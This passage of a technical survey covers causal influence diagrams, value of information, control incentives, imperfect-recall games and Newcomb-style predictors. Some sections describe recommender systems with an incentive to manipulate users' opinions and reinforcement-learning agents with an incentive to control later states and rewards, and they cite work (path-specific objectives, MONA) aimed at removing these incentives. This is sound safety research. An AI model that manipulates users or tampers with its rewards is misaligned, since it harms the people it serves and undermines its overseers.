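To define an instrumental control incentive on X, we ask what the utility would be if X took the value it would have had under another choice d, while everything else followed from the actual choice. This is a nested counterfactual, written U with subscript X_d. The incentive exists if, for some observations, every optimal policy π* has an alternative d with

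$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid\text{observations}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid\text{observations}].$$

Suppose political posts always make a user angry and apolitical posts keep the user calm, with these click rates:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Apolitical posts | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The system maximizes its click rate by showing political posts, which gives a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the user saw the political posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the rate would be 0.3. This differs from 0.6, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

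*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training agents on a nested counterfactual of this kind. The agent's score for each action leaves out any effect that passes through a sensitive variable, by holding that variable at the value it would have after some default action. If the default is to show apolitical posts, the scores are 0.3 for political posts and 0.4 for apolitical ones, so the system chooses apolitical posts. If the default is to show political posts, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so it chooses political ones. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent without an incentive to control a variable may still change it as a side effect.

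The four notions require different amounts of causal information. Value of information requires none, because it only compares policies. Value of control requires the arrows to be causal. If they are, the network's tables are enough, because we only have to replace one of them and recompute the expected utility.

Identifying a response incentive also requires structural functions. Suppose an agent sees a bit W and must match it, and W is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the value of X. W could be a coin toss that ignores X, or it could equal X when a hidden coin lands on heads and the opposite of X when it lands on tails. The two models have the same tables and the same results for every intervention. But with the coin's result held fixed, changing X changes the agent's choice only in the second model, so only that model has a response incentive on X. The row-by-row translation into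 a factored set gives W a separate factor for each value of X. These factors differ half the time, so the translation always produces a response incentive in this example.

Instrumental control incentives can be just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and a coin then lands on 0 or 1 with equal probability. A display copies the coin, and the agent gets 1 if the display and the coin agree and 0 otherwise, so it gets 1 whichever button it presses. If the buttons have no effect on the coin, there is no incentive to control the display. If pressing the other button would have reversed the coin, the display would have reversed too, and pairing that reversed display with the actual coin gives a payoff of 0. The display then meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive, although the agent can't gain anything from controlling it.

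Here the coin affects the payoff both directly and through the display. Farquhar and colleagues report that experiments cannot determine the effect along one set of paths when a variable on those paths, such as the coin, also carries the decision's influence along other paths. (Their statement of the theorem has an extra negation.) The recommender's graph has no such variable between the posts and the influenced opinions, so its tables determine the nested counterfactual.

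### Proving the value-of-information test

The test is sound because d-separation is sound. If X is not requisite, the expected utility of each option depends only on the other observations, so an optimal policy can ignore X.

To drop several non-requisite observations at once, Everitt and colleagues use the intersection axiom, which d-separation obeys. Their new policy treats the dropped observations as if they always had one fixed set of values. (This needs a small correction. The fixed values may be impossible given what the agent still observes, and an optimal policy can do anything in an impossible situation. We can instead choose possible values separately for each setting of the remaining observations.)

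Completeness here means that if X is requisite, X has value in some model on the graph. The completeness of d-separation is not enough to prove this, because it only guarantees a model in which the utility depends on X, and one option might still be best for every value of X. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 had this gap.

Everitt and colleagues instead build a model in which the agent must guess a hidden sign. In the simplest case, an open path without colliders connects X to the utility. A fair coin sets the sign S to 1 or −1, X is a copy of S, and the utility is S times the agent's choice, which is also 1 or −1. An agent that sees X can always get 1, while one that doesn't gets 0 on average.

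If the path has colliders, the agent must observe each of them or one of their descendants, because otherwise the path would not be open. The model then has independent random signs S₀, S₁, …, Sₘ. X equals S₀, and each collider Cᵢ is the product of the signs on either side of it. The agent has to match Sₘ, which it can find by multiplying its observations together:

$$X\,C_1C_2\cdots C_m=S_0\,(S_0S_1)(S_1S_2)\cdots(S_{m-1}S_m)=S_m.$$

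Without X, both values of Sₘ are equally likely given the colliders. X is therefore valuable even though it may be independent of Sₘ, just as a decryption key is valuable to someone who has the encrypted message.

The completeness proofs for the other tests also construct models. In the model for instrumental control, each variable on the path from the decision to the utility copies the one before it, so the decision determines the utility through all the variables between them.

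### Observations that are functions of one another

In a factored set model, let U_d be the utility if the agent chooses d, a function on the set that doesn't depend on the agent's own factors. Suppose that for every option d, X is structurally independent of U_d given the agent's other observations. Then the expected value of U_d given those observations doesn't depend on X, so the agent can ignore X. This argument uses only the soundness theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, so X can be any function on the set.

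For example, suppose an agent sees two fair coins and gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the noisy reading of their sum from the earlier example. In a graph with an arrow from each coin to the reading, both coins are requisite. But given the sum, the history of the reading contains only the noise, so the agent needs to know only the sum. With four possible guesses, this reduces the number of pure policies from 4⁴ = 256 to 4³ = 64. A graph would show this only if the modeller added the sum as a node between the coins and the reading.

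We have to remove redundant observations one at a time, repeating the test after each removal, because structural independence does not obey intersection. If the agent sees both the pair of coins and their sum, either one is redundant given the other. Its guess is right 90 percent of the time if it sees at least one of them. If we remove both, its best guess is that the reading is 1, which is right only 47.5 percent of the time.

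The completeness half transfers to the nodes of a translated network because the translation preserves the expected utility of every policy. A version also holds for derived quantities if we can choose the payoffs. If X and Z are not structurally independent given the other observations, some product distribution makes them dependent given those observations. Some value z of Z then has different probabilities for two possible values of X, with the other observations the same. If we offer the agent a bet on z at odds between these probabilities, it should accept for one value of X and decline for the other, so X is worth observing.

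Control incentives are harder to transfer. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1, a display copies the choice, and the payoff equals the number chosen. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the display if the payoff depends on the choice through the display, but not if it depends on the choice directly. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show why the arrows have to represent the full causal structure. In a factored set, the display and the payoff are the same functions in both cases, so the model does not show whether the incentive exists.

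### A forecast that is right 55 percent of the time

A requisite observation has value in some model on the graph, but it may have none in the model we are studying. Suppose the forecast in the umbrella example is right only 55 percent of the time, with the same payoffs and the same 0.3 probability of rain.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Probability of rain given it | Take | Leave |
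|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.48 | 0.34 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Dry | 0.52 | 0.26 | 77.4 | 74.0 |

Taking the umbrella is best after either forecast, so the agent's expected utility is 77 with or without the forecast. The forecast is therefore worth nothing, although it is evidence about the weather and is requisite in the graph.

With these payoffs, the agent should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 2/9. A dry forecast brings the probability below 2/9 only if the forecast is right more than 60 percent of the time. Beyond that, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.35, so the forecast is worth 7 at 80 percent and 14 if it is always right. (A forecast that is right less than 40 percent of the time is also valuable, because the agent can do the opposite of what it suggests.)

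When the forecast is 55 percent accurate, small changes to the numbers don't affect the agent's choice. It still always takes the umbrella if the probability of rain is between 0.29 and 0.31 and the accuracy is between 53 and 57 percent. It also does so at the original probabilities if each payoff changes by up to 1.5 in either direction. The umbrella decision is therefore constant, and so independent of the forecast, throughout an open range of models, even though an arrow joins the two.

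Strong completeness therefore fails for optimal agents. An independence that holds throughout an open set of product distributions has to be structural, but this theorem requires all the factors to vary freely, including the two that determine what the agent does after each forecast. An optimal agent keeps both of these at "take the umbrella" while the other factors vary, so the resulting distributions never fill such an open set and the theorem does not apply to them.

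Soundness holds for every policy, whether or not it is optimal, because fixing a policy turns the diagram into a Bayesian network.

The failure of strong completeness matters to anyone who tries to infer a graph from an agent's behaviour. Someone who recorded the forecasts and the agent's choices for years would find no dependence between them, and might conclude that the agent never hears the forecast. Such a coincidence is negligible in Meek's theorem, but here it would have probability 1/5 if the forecast's accuracy were equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 percent.

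A pure policy also produces independences that we can find from the graph. For example, the umbrella is independent of the payoff given the forecast. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) accounts for these by treating a decision as known once all its observations are known, much as D-separation does for deterministic nodes. No such rule can show that the umbrella is independent of a 55 percent forecast, because the graph is the same for an 80 percent forecast, on which the umbrella does depend.

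To find out whether an observation has value in a particular model, we have to compute the best expected utility with and without it. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) addresses this computation for influence diagrams that may have several decisions.

### Several decisions

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the value-of-information test to an agent that makes several decisions. A diagram is soluble if we can order the decisions so that the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This is always the case if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, but some diagrams with forgetting are soluble too. In a soluble diagram, we repeatedly remove arrows from non-requisite observations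 until none are left. An observed chance node has value in some model exactly when its arrow remains.

The models used to prove completeness for one decision are not enough here. Suppose the agent first sees a random bit Z and chooses a bit X, then sees both Z and X and makes a second choice. If its only task is to make the second choice equal Z, it doesn't need to see Z before making the first.

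van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a second task. A hidden string has two random bits, at positions 0 and 1, and before its second choice the agent sees only the bit at position X. It then has to name a position and the bit at that position. It gets one point if the bit is right and another if the position equals Z. To be certain of both points, it must set X equal to Z, so it needs to see Z before the first choice. If it doesn't, the best expected score is 1.75 instead of 2.

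The theorem does not cover memories of past decisions. Suppose the agent makes two choices and the payoff depends only on them. Under the graph test, the first choice is requisite for the second, but the agent can plan both in advance, so remembering the first has no value.

In diagrams that are not soluble, remembering a past decision can be valuable. For example, an agent might see how a fair coin landed before making its first choice, then have to name the result when it can see only that choice. Using the first choice to record the result raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 1. Carey and colleagues give three conditions on a graph that together guarantee that every observation, including memories of past decisions, has value in some model. They show that one requirement of a test published by Lee and Bareinboim in 2020 is necessary for ruling out such value. Whether the test's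 other requirements are necessary remains open.

For the other three notions, van Merwijk and colleagues left multiple decisions to future work. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing a policy for all later decisions, so that only one decision remains. *MONA* (2025) also applies the instrumental control test separately to each action of an AI agent. It shows that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while one trained only on each action's immediate reward and approval does not.

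No completeness theorem seems to have appeared since the one by Carey and colleagues. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) still cites the criteria of Everitt and colleagues as the way to describe the incentives a system already has. Its own approach is to add an incentive to a running agent and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes.

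## A player who forgets its first move: several decisions and several agents

An agent that makes several decisions may forget earlier ones. If it also has an opponent, the game may then have no stable solution. Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1, forgets the choice, and then chooses 0 or 1 again. An opponent guesses 0 or 1 without seeing either choice. The player wins if its two choices match each other and differ from the guess. Otherwise the opponent wins.

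Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) use this game in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* to show that there may be no Nash equilibrium when a player is forgetful. A Nash equilibrium consists of a policy for each agent such that no agent could do better by changing only its own.

### One factor for each choice

With one binary factor for each choice and one for the guess, the factored set has eight points. Let p and q be the probabilities that the player's first and second choices are 1, and let g be the probability that the guess is 1. The player wins with probability

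$$pq(1-g)+(1-p)(1-q)g.$$

This is a weighted average of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), so the player can guarantee only the smaller of these two numbers. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller number is at most 1/4. Setting p = q = 1/2 achieves this, so the most the player can guarantee is 1/4.

Suppose the game had a Nash equilibrium. The player could win with probability 1 − g by choosing 1 both times, or with probability g by choosing 0 both times. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so in equilibrium the player would win with probability at least 1/2. But the opponent would also be making its best guess against p and q, which limits that probability to at most 1/4. This is a contradiction, so no equilibrium exists.

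We can restore the equilibrium by adding a factor for a fair coin that the player sees before both choices and the opponent never sees. If the player copies the coin both times, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent guesses. It can't guarantee more, because an opponent that guesses at random wins at least half the time. Copying the coin and guessing at random are therefore best responses to each other. If the opponent could see the coin too, they would be playing the original game after either coin result, and the player could again guarantee only 1/4.

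Without the coin, the two choices have disjoint histories, so by soundness they are independent under every policy. They can match reliably only if each is predictable, and then the opponent can guess them.

The player's possible pairs of choices are 00, 01, 10 and 11, a set with four factorizations. Only one of them leaves the game without an equilibrium:

| Player's factors | Guarantee | Equilibrium |
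|---|---|---|
| First choice, second choice | 1/4 | No |
| First choice, whether they match | 1/2 | Yes |
| Second choice, whether they match | 1/2 | Yes |
| The pair as a whole | 1/2 | Yes |

In the second row, for example, the player can make its first choice at random and always match it later. But a player that has forgotten its first choice can't do this unless it can still see something it also saw the first time, such as the coin.

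Nash's proof that equilibria exist requires any average of two best responses to also be a best response. Against a random guess, choosing 1 twice and choosing 0 twice each win half the time. Averaging their probabilities separately for each factor gives p = q = 1/2, which wins only a quarter of the time. Averaging the two joint distributions would still win half the time, but the result is not a product distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem in their completeness proof by changing one factor at a time.

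### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists call a policy behavioural if the agent randomizes independently at each decision, and mixed if it randomizes once, at the start, among its pure policies. A behavioural policy is a product distribution on separate decision factors, while a mixed policy is a distribution on a single factor whose answers are pure policies.

An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when it made them. An agent with perfect recall may still not know what other agents did, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls this lack of knowledge imperfect information. For instance, the opponent in the guessing game observes nothing, but it has perfect recall because it has no earlier decisions or observations to forget.

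Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that for an agent with perfect recall, every mixed policy has an equivalent behavioural policy, which gives the same distribution over outcomes whatever the other agents do. At each decision, the behavioural policy uses the mixed policy's conditional probabilities given what the agent remembers. If the player remembered its first choice, it would have three factors: the first choice, the second choice after a 0, and the second choice after a 1. If these factors produce a 1 with probabilities 1/2, 0 and 1 respectively, the two choices always match, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. The player then needs no coin to coordinate its choices, because the first choice is random and the second copies it.

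The forgetful player has no equivalent behavioural policy, since independent choices can't be both random and certain to match. The opposite conversion, from behavioural to mixed, still works for this player, but it can fail for an agent that doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. Fox and colleagues call such an agent absent-minded. Their example, from Piccione and Rubinstein, is a driver who passes two exits that look the same and can't remember at either one whether it is the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. If the driver takes each exit with probability x, the expected payoff is

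$$4x(1-x)+(1-x)^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. A factored set with one factor for both exits would force the driver to do the same thing at each, so the best payoff would be 1. With two unrestricted factors, the driver could pass the first exit and take the second, for a payoff of 4. The right model has two factors with the same probabilities, but a factored set alone can't express this restriction. Fox and colleagues express it by adding a node for the decision rule, with an arrow to each decision. Each decision then draws independently from that rule.

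An absent-minded agent may therefore do strictly better by randomizing, even without an opponent. An agent that is forgetful but not absent-minded never needs to randomize against fixed opponents, because its expected utility is linear in each factor's probability.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) argues that these models suit AI agents better than people, since it is clear what an AI agent will and won't remember. For instance, an agent deployed in the real world generally can't access what its simulated copies observed earlier.

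### Strategic relevance

In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) give each agent its own decision and utility nodes in a shared graph. If every agent has perfect recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, because Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies and Kuhn's theorem lets us convert each agent's mixed policy into a behavioural one.

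Koller and Milch call decision D′ strategically relevant to decision D if finding the best rule for D can require knowing the rule for D′. To test for this, we add a new parent to D′. D′ is relevant unless D and its observations d-separate the new parent from all the agent's utilities downstream of D. In the guessing game, each of the player's choices is relevant to the other. If the player remembered its first choice, that choice would block the path from its new parent to the payoff and would no longer be relevant to the second.

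An agent has sufficient recall if its own decisions contain no cycle of strategic relevance. A game has sufficient information if there is no such cycle among the decisions of all the agents together. Fox and colleagues list what these conditions guarantee:

| Result | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Some pure policy is a best response | No absent-mindedness |
| Every behavioural policy has an equivalent mixed policy | No absent-mindedness |
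| Every mixed policy has an equivalent behavioural policy | Perfect recall |
| An equilibrium in mixed policies exists | None |
| An equilibrium in behavioural policies exists | Sufficient recall |
| An equilibrium in pure policies exists | Sufficient information |

Sufficient recall is weaker than perfect recall. Suppose the player scored one point for each choice that differed from the guess, whether or not its choices matched. Forgetting the first choice would do no harm, and the game would have an equilibrium in which everyone chooses at random. Kuhn's equivalence would still fail, because a player that based both choices on one coin flip would always score 0 or 2, while a player that made each choice independently at random would sometimes score 1.

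Fox and colleagues show that, without sufficient recall, deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm solves the general problem. An equilibrium in mixed policies always exists, but a mixed policy can take exponentially more numbers to write down than a behavioural one.

### A pig breeder without records

Forgetting can also be a deliberate simplification. Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001), drop the traditional assumption that an agent in an influence diagram remembers everything. In a limited-memory influence diagram, the agent making a decision knows only the values of the variables with arrows into that decision.

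Their example is a breeder who sells a pig after four months, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months, a vet runs an imperfect test for the disease and can then give an injection for 100 kroner. A breeder who keeps full records has 2, 8 and 32 possible observations at the three decisions. One binary factor per observation gives 42 factors and 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) pure policies. A breeder who knows only the month and the current test result has six factors and 64 pure policies. The best policy is worth 729 kroner with records and 727 without them.

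Lauritzen and Nilsson find a policy by improving the rule for one decision at a time while holding the others fixed. They start with random treatment in every month, which is worth 644 kroner. Changing the third month's rule to "treat after a positive test" raises this to 667, and making the same change in the second month raises it to 690. Never treating in the first month raises it to 727, and no further change to a single rule helps.

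Such a policy is only a local maximum, and reaching a better one might require changing several rules at once. In the guessing game, suppose the opponent guesses 1 with probability 0.4. Choosing 0 twice wins with probability 0.4 and choosing 1 twice wins with probability 0.6, but changing only one choice from 0 to 1 reduces the probability of winning to zero. Starting with random choices avoids the problem here. The method first changes one choice to 1, which raises the probability of winning from 0.25 to 0.3, and then changes the other to 1.

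Every diagram without forgetting is soluble. If a diagram is soluble, the method finds a best policy when it starts from random choices and updates the decisions in the right order. The breeder's limited-memory diagram is not soluble, but Lauritzen and Nilsson make it soluble by also revealing the previous month's treatment, test result and true state of health. The best policy with this extra information is worth 732 kroner, so no policy without it could beat 727 kroner by more than 5.

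*Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the graph is close to a tree and the variables have few values. It also shows that the best policy can be approximated efficiently in these cases. The paper's exact algorithm solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible solutions.

### Diagrams and game trees

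A game tree shows a game as a sequence of branching moves, with payoffs at the leaves. An information set groups the points of the tree that an agent can't tell apart when it moves. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives translations from game trees to multi-agent influence diagrams and back.

To turn a diagram into a tree, we put its chance and decision nodes in an order that respects the arrows and branch on each in turn. Two points in the tree where the same agent makes the same decision belong to one information set if the agent has observed the same values at both. The guessing game has no arrows between its three decisions, so all six orders are possible, and each gives a tree with eight leaves. A player that forgets its first choice therefore looks the same in the diagram as two teammates who choose without communicating.

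The tree grows exponentially with the number of nodes in the diagram. The pig diagram has ten binary variables besides the utilities, so its full tree has 1,024 leaves. Branching only on the tests and treatments reduces this to 64. This smaller tree is enough to find the best policy, but it omits the pig's health, so we may not be able to recover the original diagram from it.

A tree can also fail to show subgames, which are parts of a game that the agents can solve separately. Hammond and colleagues give a diagram with four subgames, not counting the whole game, none of which are subgames in the corresponding tree. Solving subgames separately can be exponentially faster than solving the whole tree.

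To translate a tree into a diagram, the modeller has to say which points in the tree represent the same real-world variable. Suppose a taxi driver chooses between two hotels after seeing where a rival has stopped. The tree has a separate decision point for the driver after each of the rival's choices, while the diagram can use one decision node with one observation. If the modeller doesn't say that these points represent the same variable, the translation gives each information set its own node.

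The diagram may also need entries for combinations that never occur in the tree, for example when one choice ends the game early. Hammond and colleagues fill these entries with an empty value or a utility of zero, and treat policies that differ only in these entries as equivalent. The entries can take a lot of space in ordinary probability tables. If the probabilities are stored as small trees instead, the diagram never needs to be larger than the game tree.

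Both translations preserve Nash equilibria. Some of these equilibria rely on threats that an agent would not carry out, such as the second taxi driver's threat to follow the rival to the expensive hotel, which would give the second driver a payoff of 2 instead of 3. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also subgame perfect in the tree, but the converse can fail because the diagram may have more subgames.

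### Games in product form

In 1971, Hans Witsenhausen proposed a model that puts chance and decisions into one product set. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) extends it to games. In the extended model, each agent makes a single decision and a player is a group of agents with common preferences, so the forgetful player consists of two agents.

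A configuration specifies the state of chance and every agent's action. In a finite game, each agent has a partition of the configurations. The agent can't distinguish configurations in the same part, so it must take the same action in all of them. The guessing game has eight configurations, and none of the three agents can distinguish between any of them. If the player remembered its first choice, its second agent's partition would have two parts, one for each value of that choice.

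The model doesn't require an order of play. It only has to be playable, which means that for any strategies and any state of chance, exactly one configuration is consistent with all the strategies. Heymann and colleagues illustrate this with three people who sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each holds out a hand to the left or right, and if two hands touch, the third person hears a clap. Each person's choice may depend on whether they hear a clap. Any three strategies have exactly one consistent outcome, but nobody can go first. (The paper checks only strategies that react to the clap. Constant strategies work too, because fixing one person's hand puts the other two in order.)

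An influence diagram can't represent this game directly because the diagram's graph can't contain cycles. A factored set model can, with one factor for each person's strategy. Each of the three people has four strategies, so the set has 64 points, and each point determines one outcome. Every hand's history contains all three factors, so no hand is strictly before another in structural time.

The set of configurations is a product, but it isn't generally a factored set of the kind we need, because the actions may be dependent. In the guessing game with the coin, for example, the two choices always match. The independent factors come from the random numbers between 0 and 1 that Heymann and colleagues assign, one to each agent. In a behavioural policy, an agent may use only its own number, while in a mixed policy it may use the numbers of all its player's agents. Once the strategies are fixed,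 these numbers and the state of chance determine the configuration. If we treat chance as one factor or divide it into independent parts, this is a factored set model with labelled agents, except that the random numbers are continuous.

In their games in product form, Heymann and colleagues keep the distribution of the random numbers fixed and vary the functions that use them, whereas in the factored set models above, the functions are fixed and the agent chooses the probabilities. We can convert a finite game in product form into a factored set model by replacing each agent's random number with a factor whose answers are that agent's pure strategies. The game also specifies preferences and which agents belong to which player, which a factored set model leaves out.

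In this setting, Heymann and colleagues prove Kuhn's theorem for continuous actions and for games whose order of play can vary. They also prove a converse, that behavioural policies can replace all mixed ones only if the player has perfect recall.

In *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) apply Witsenhausen's model to causation, with a separate source of randomness for each variable. They define a variable's predecessors as the smallest set of variables on which its information depends, so this set is similar to a history. Their independence test checks whether two sets are disjoint, and it agrees with d-separation on acyclic graphs. It also reduces the three rules of the do-calculus to one condition that applies to models with cycles. Unlike histories, which contain factors, the sets in this test contain variables.

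### Shared signals and different beliefs

Different agents can also share a source of randomness. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a policy for each agent at random and recommends it, and no agent gains by deviating. Fox and colleagues give an example in which the timing of the recommendation matters. Alice is hardworking or lazy with equal probability and sends one of two free signals to Bob, who decides whether to hire her. If Bob hires her, he gets 10 if she is hardworking and 0 if she is lazy. If he doesn't, he gets 6. Alice gets 4 from the job if she is hardworking and 6 if she is lazy.

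If the mediator recommends complete policies at the start, a lazy Alice knows which signal a hardworking Alice would send and can copy it, so Bob never hires her. The expected payoffs are then 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob. The mediator can instead pick a signal at random, tell Bob to hire Alice only if he receives it, and reveal it to Alice only if she is hardworking. A lazy Alice then sends the right signal half the time. When Bob receives it, Alice is hardworking with probability 2/3, so his expected payoff from hiring her is 20/3. The overall expected payoffs rise to 3.5 for Alice and 6.5 for Bob. In a factored set model, the mediator's factor is in the history of Alice's signal given that she is hardworking, but not given that she is lazy.

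These examples assume that all the agents agree about the game. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that multi-agent influence diagrams can't in general represent agents with different beliefs about the game or about one another's beliefs. Suppose the player in the guessing game has a coin, but the opponent thinks the player doesn't and expects the player to choose at random each time. The opponent expects to win with probability 3/4, although the true probability is 1/2. If winning is worth 1, the opponent would refuse a payment of 0.6 to call off the game, and would lose 0.1 on average by refusing.

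A factored set with a single product distribution can't represent both views. We could give each agent its own distribution on a set that includes the coin, where the player ignores the coin under the opponent's distribution. Games in product form already allow each player to have its own beliefs about chance. They can also include a factor for each player's type, as in the Bayesian games that economists use to model private information.

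## A transparent box filled by a predictor: what it means for an agent to observe something

Someone faces two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. The person can take both boxes or only the second. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the second box if it predicted that the person would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

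This is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. (In the original, the second box is opaque.) The person has four pure policies:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

Once an agent sees that the second box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the second. But an agent whose policy is to take both rarely sees a full box. Taking only the second box when it is full is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 50.03 percent of the time.

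### Where the cycle comes from

An influence diagram of this problem needs an information link from the box to the choice, because the person looks before choosing. It also needs an arrow from the choice to the box, because the predictor fills the box according to what the person would do. The two arrows form a cycle, which an influence diagram can't contain.

Dropping either arrow changes the problem. Without the arrow from the choice to the box, the probability of a full box is the same for every policy, and taking both is always better by $1,000. Without the information link, the person can't treat a full box and an empty one differently, so the best available policy is worth $990,000.

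MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) argue in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. Suppose the predictor instead tried to fill the box exactly when the person would actually take only that box. If the person always takes one box, the predictor is right only if it fills the box, and if they always take both, only if it leaves the box empty. If they take one when it is full and both when it is empty, either prediction is right. If they take both when it is full and one when it is empty, every prediction is wrong, so this version of the problem is not playable in Witsenhausen's terms. The predictor can avoid this difficulty by predicting only what the person would do on seeing a full box, because every policy specifies that choice.

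### Nodes for tables and decision rules

The first repair gives every node a new parent, whose value is a whole probability table for a chance or utility node and a decision rule for a decision node. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls the new nodes mechanisms and the enlarged diagram a mechanised graph. Philip Dawid had proposed such nodes in 2002 but did not study how they depend on one another. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), he still considers a graph with extra, non-random nodes for interventions the cleanest way to represent causation.

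In the transparent Newcomb problem, the mechanised graph now has an arrow from the decision rule to the box's mechanism and another from that mechanism to the box. The choice still has an information link from the box, and it also has an arrow from the decision rule. There is no longer a cycle, because the decision rule, which includes what the person would do on seeing a full box, comes before the box, and the actual choice comes after it. An ordinary influence diagram could also avoid the cycle by replacing the choice with a single decision among the four policies, made before the predictor acts, whereas the mechanised graph keeps both the policy and the choice.

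Some definitions of a mechanised graph don't allow the arrow from the decision rule to the box's mechanism. Hammond and colleagues add arrows between mechanisms only when they lead into decision rules, so the predictor would have to be a second agent that decides whether to fill the box. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) allows arrows between any two mechanisms.

Arrows into a decision rule show what the agent would adapt to. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.70 by choosing right and 0.30 by choosing left. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had learned this, it would choose left, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for finding cheese to the mouse's decision rule.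 Moving the cheese just once would not change the rule, because the mouse could not learn about the move.

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if agents can adapt their policies to it, and post-policy if it comes too late for them to do so. In the umbrella example, the forecasters' swap is pre-policy if the agent knows about it when choosing its policy, and post-policy otherwise.

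The new arrows can themselves form cycles. The person's rule may depend on the predictor's reliability, which is part of the box's mechanism, while the box's mechanism depends on the person's rule. Here we can remove the cycle by giving the predictor's reliability its own node. In a game where each player's best rule depends on the other's, the cycle usually remains, and there may be several solutions or none.

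### Which independence results apply

Once we fix all the mechanisms, the original nodes form an ordinary Bayesian network, so d-separation is sound and complete in the usual sense. Hammond and colleagues condition on every mechanism when they ask about the original nodes.

Observing a choice is different from observing the rule behind it. In one example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm that can't see how hard-working the worker is decides whether to hire. The game has several kinds of equilibrium, and learning that the worker went to university leaves two possible values for the worker's expected payoff, 3.5 and 4. Learning that the worker's rule is always to go leaves only 3.5.

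D-separation can also show which mechanisms a decision rule has to respond to. For this test, Hammond and colleagues remove all the arrows between mechanisms, which leaves an acyclic graph. A mechanism can affect an agent's set of best responses exactly when one of two things holds in this graph:

- The decision and its observations do not d-separate the mechanism from the agent's utilities downstream of the decision.
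- The mechanism is d-connected to the observations when we condition on nothing.

The first condition extends Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance to the tables of chance and utility nodes. To see why the second condition matters, suppose the person with the umbrella can see the weather through a window. The probability of rain then doesn't affect which choice is best in each kind of weather. But if it never rains, a best response can include any choice for rainy weather, so the set of best responses still depends on that probability.

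If we keep the arrows between mechanisms, they form no cycle, and every mechanism has a distribution given its parents, then the enlarged graph is a Bayesian network, so d-separation is sound for it. Strong completeness can still fail, as it did for the weak forecast.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) relies on a 1996 result by Pearl and Dechter that d-separation is still valid in cyclic graphs. This can't hold without some condition on the solutions. For example, suppose the predictor goes by the person's actual choice, and the policy is drawn as two nodes with arrows into that choice, one for what the person does when the second box is full and one for what they do when it is empty. The two nodes are d-separated because the choice is a collider between them. But only three of the four policies have a consistent outcome. If there is an outcome, someone who takes both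 boxes when the second is full must also take both when it is empty, so the two nodes are dependent.

### Garrabrant's two conditions

The second repair starts from a factored set and asks when an agent can be said to observe an event. Garrabrant's definition needs a variable for the agent's options and another for what it cares about. The agent observes an event E if

1. its options are structurally independent of whether E happens, and
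2. given that E does not happen, its options are structurally independent of what it cares about.

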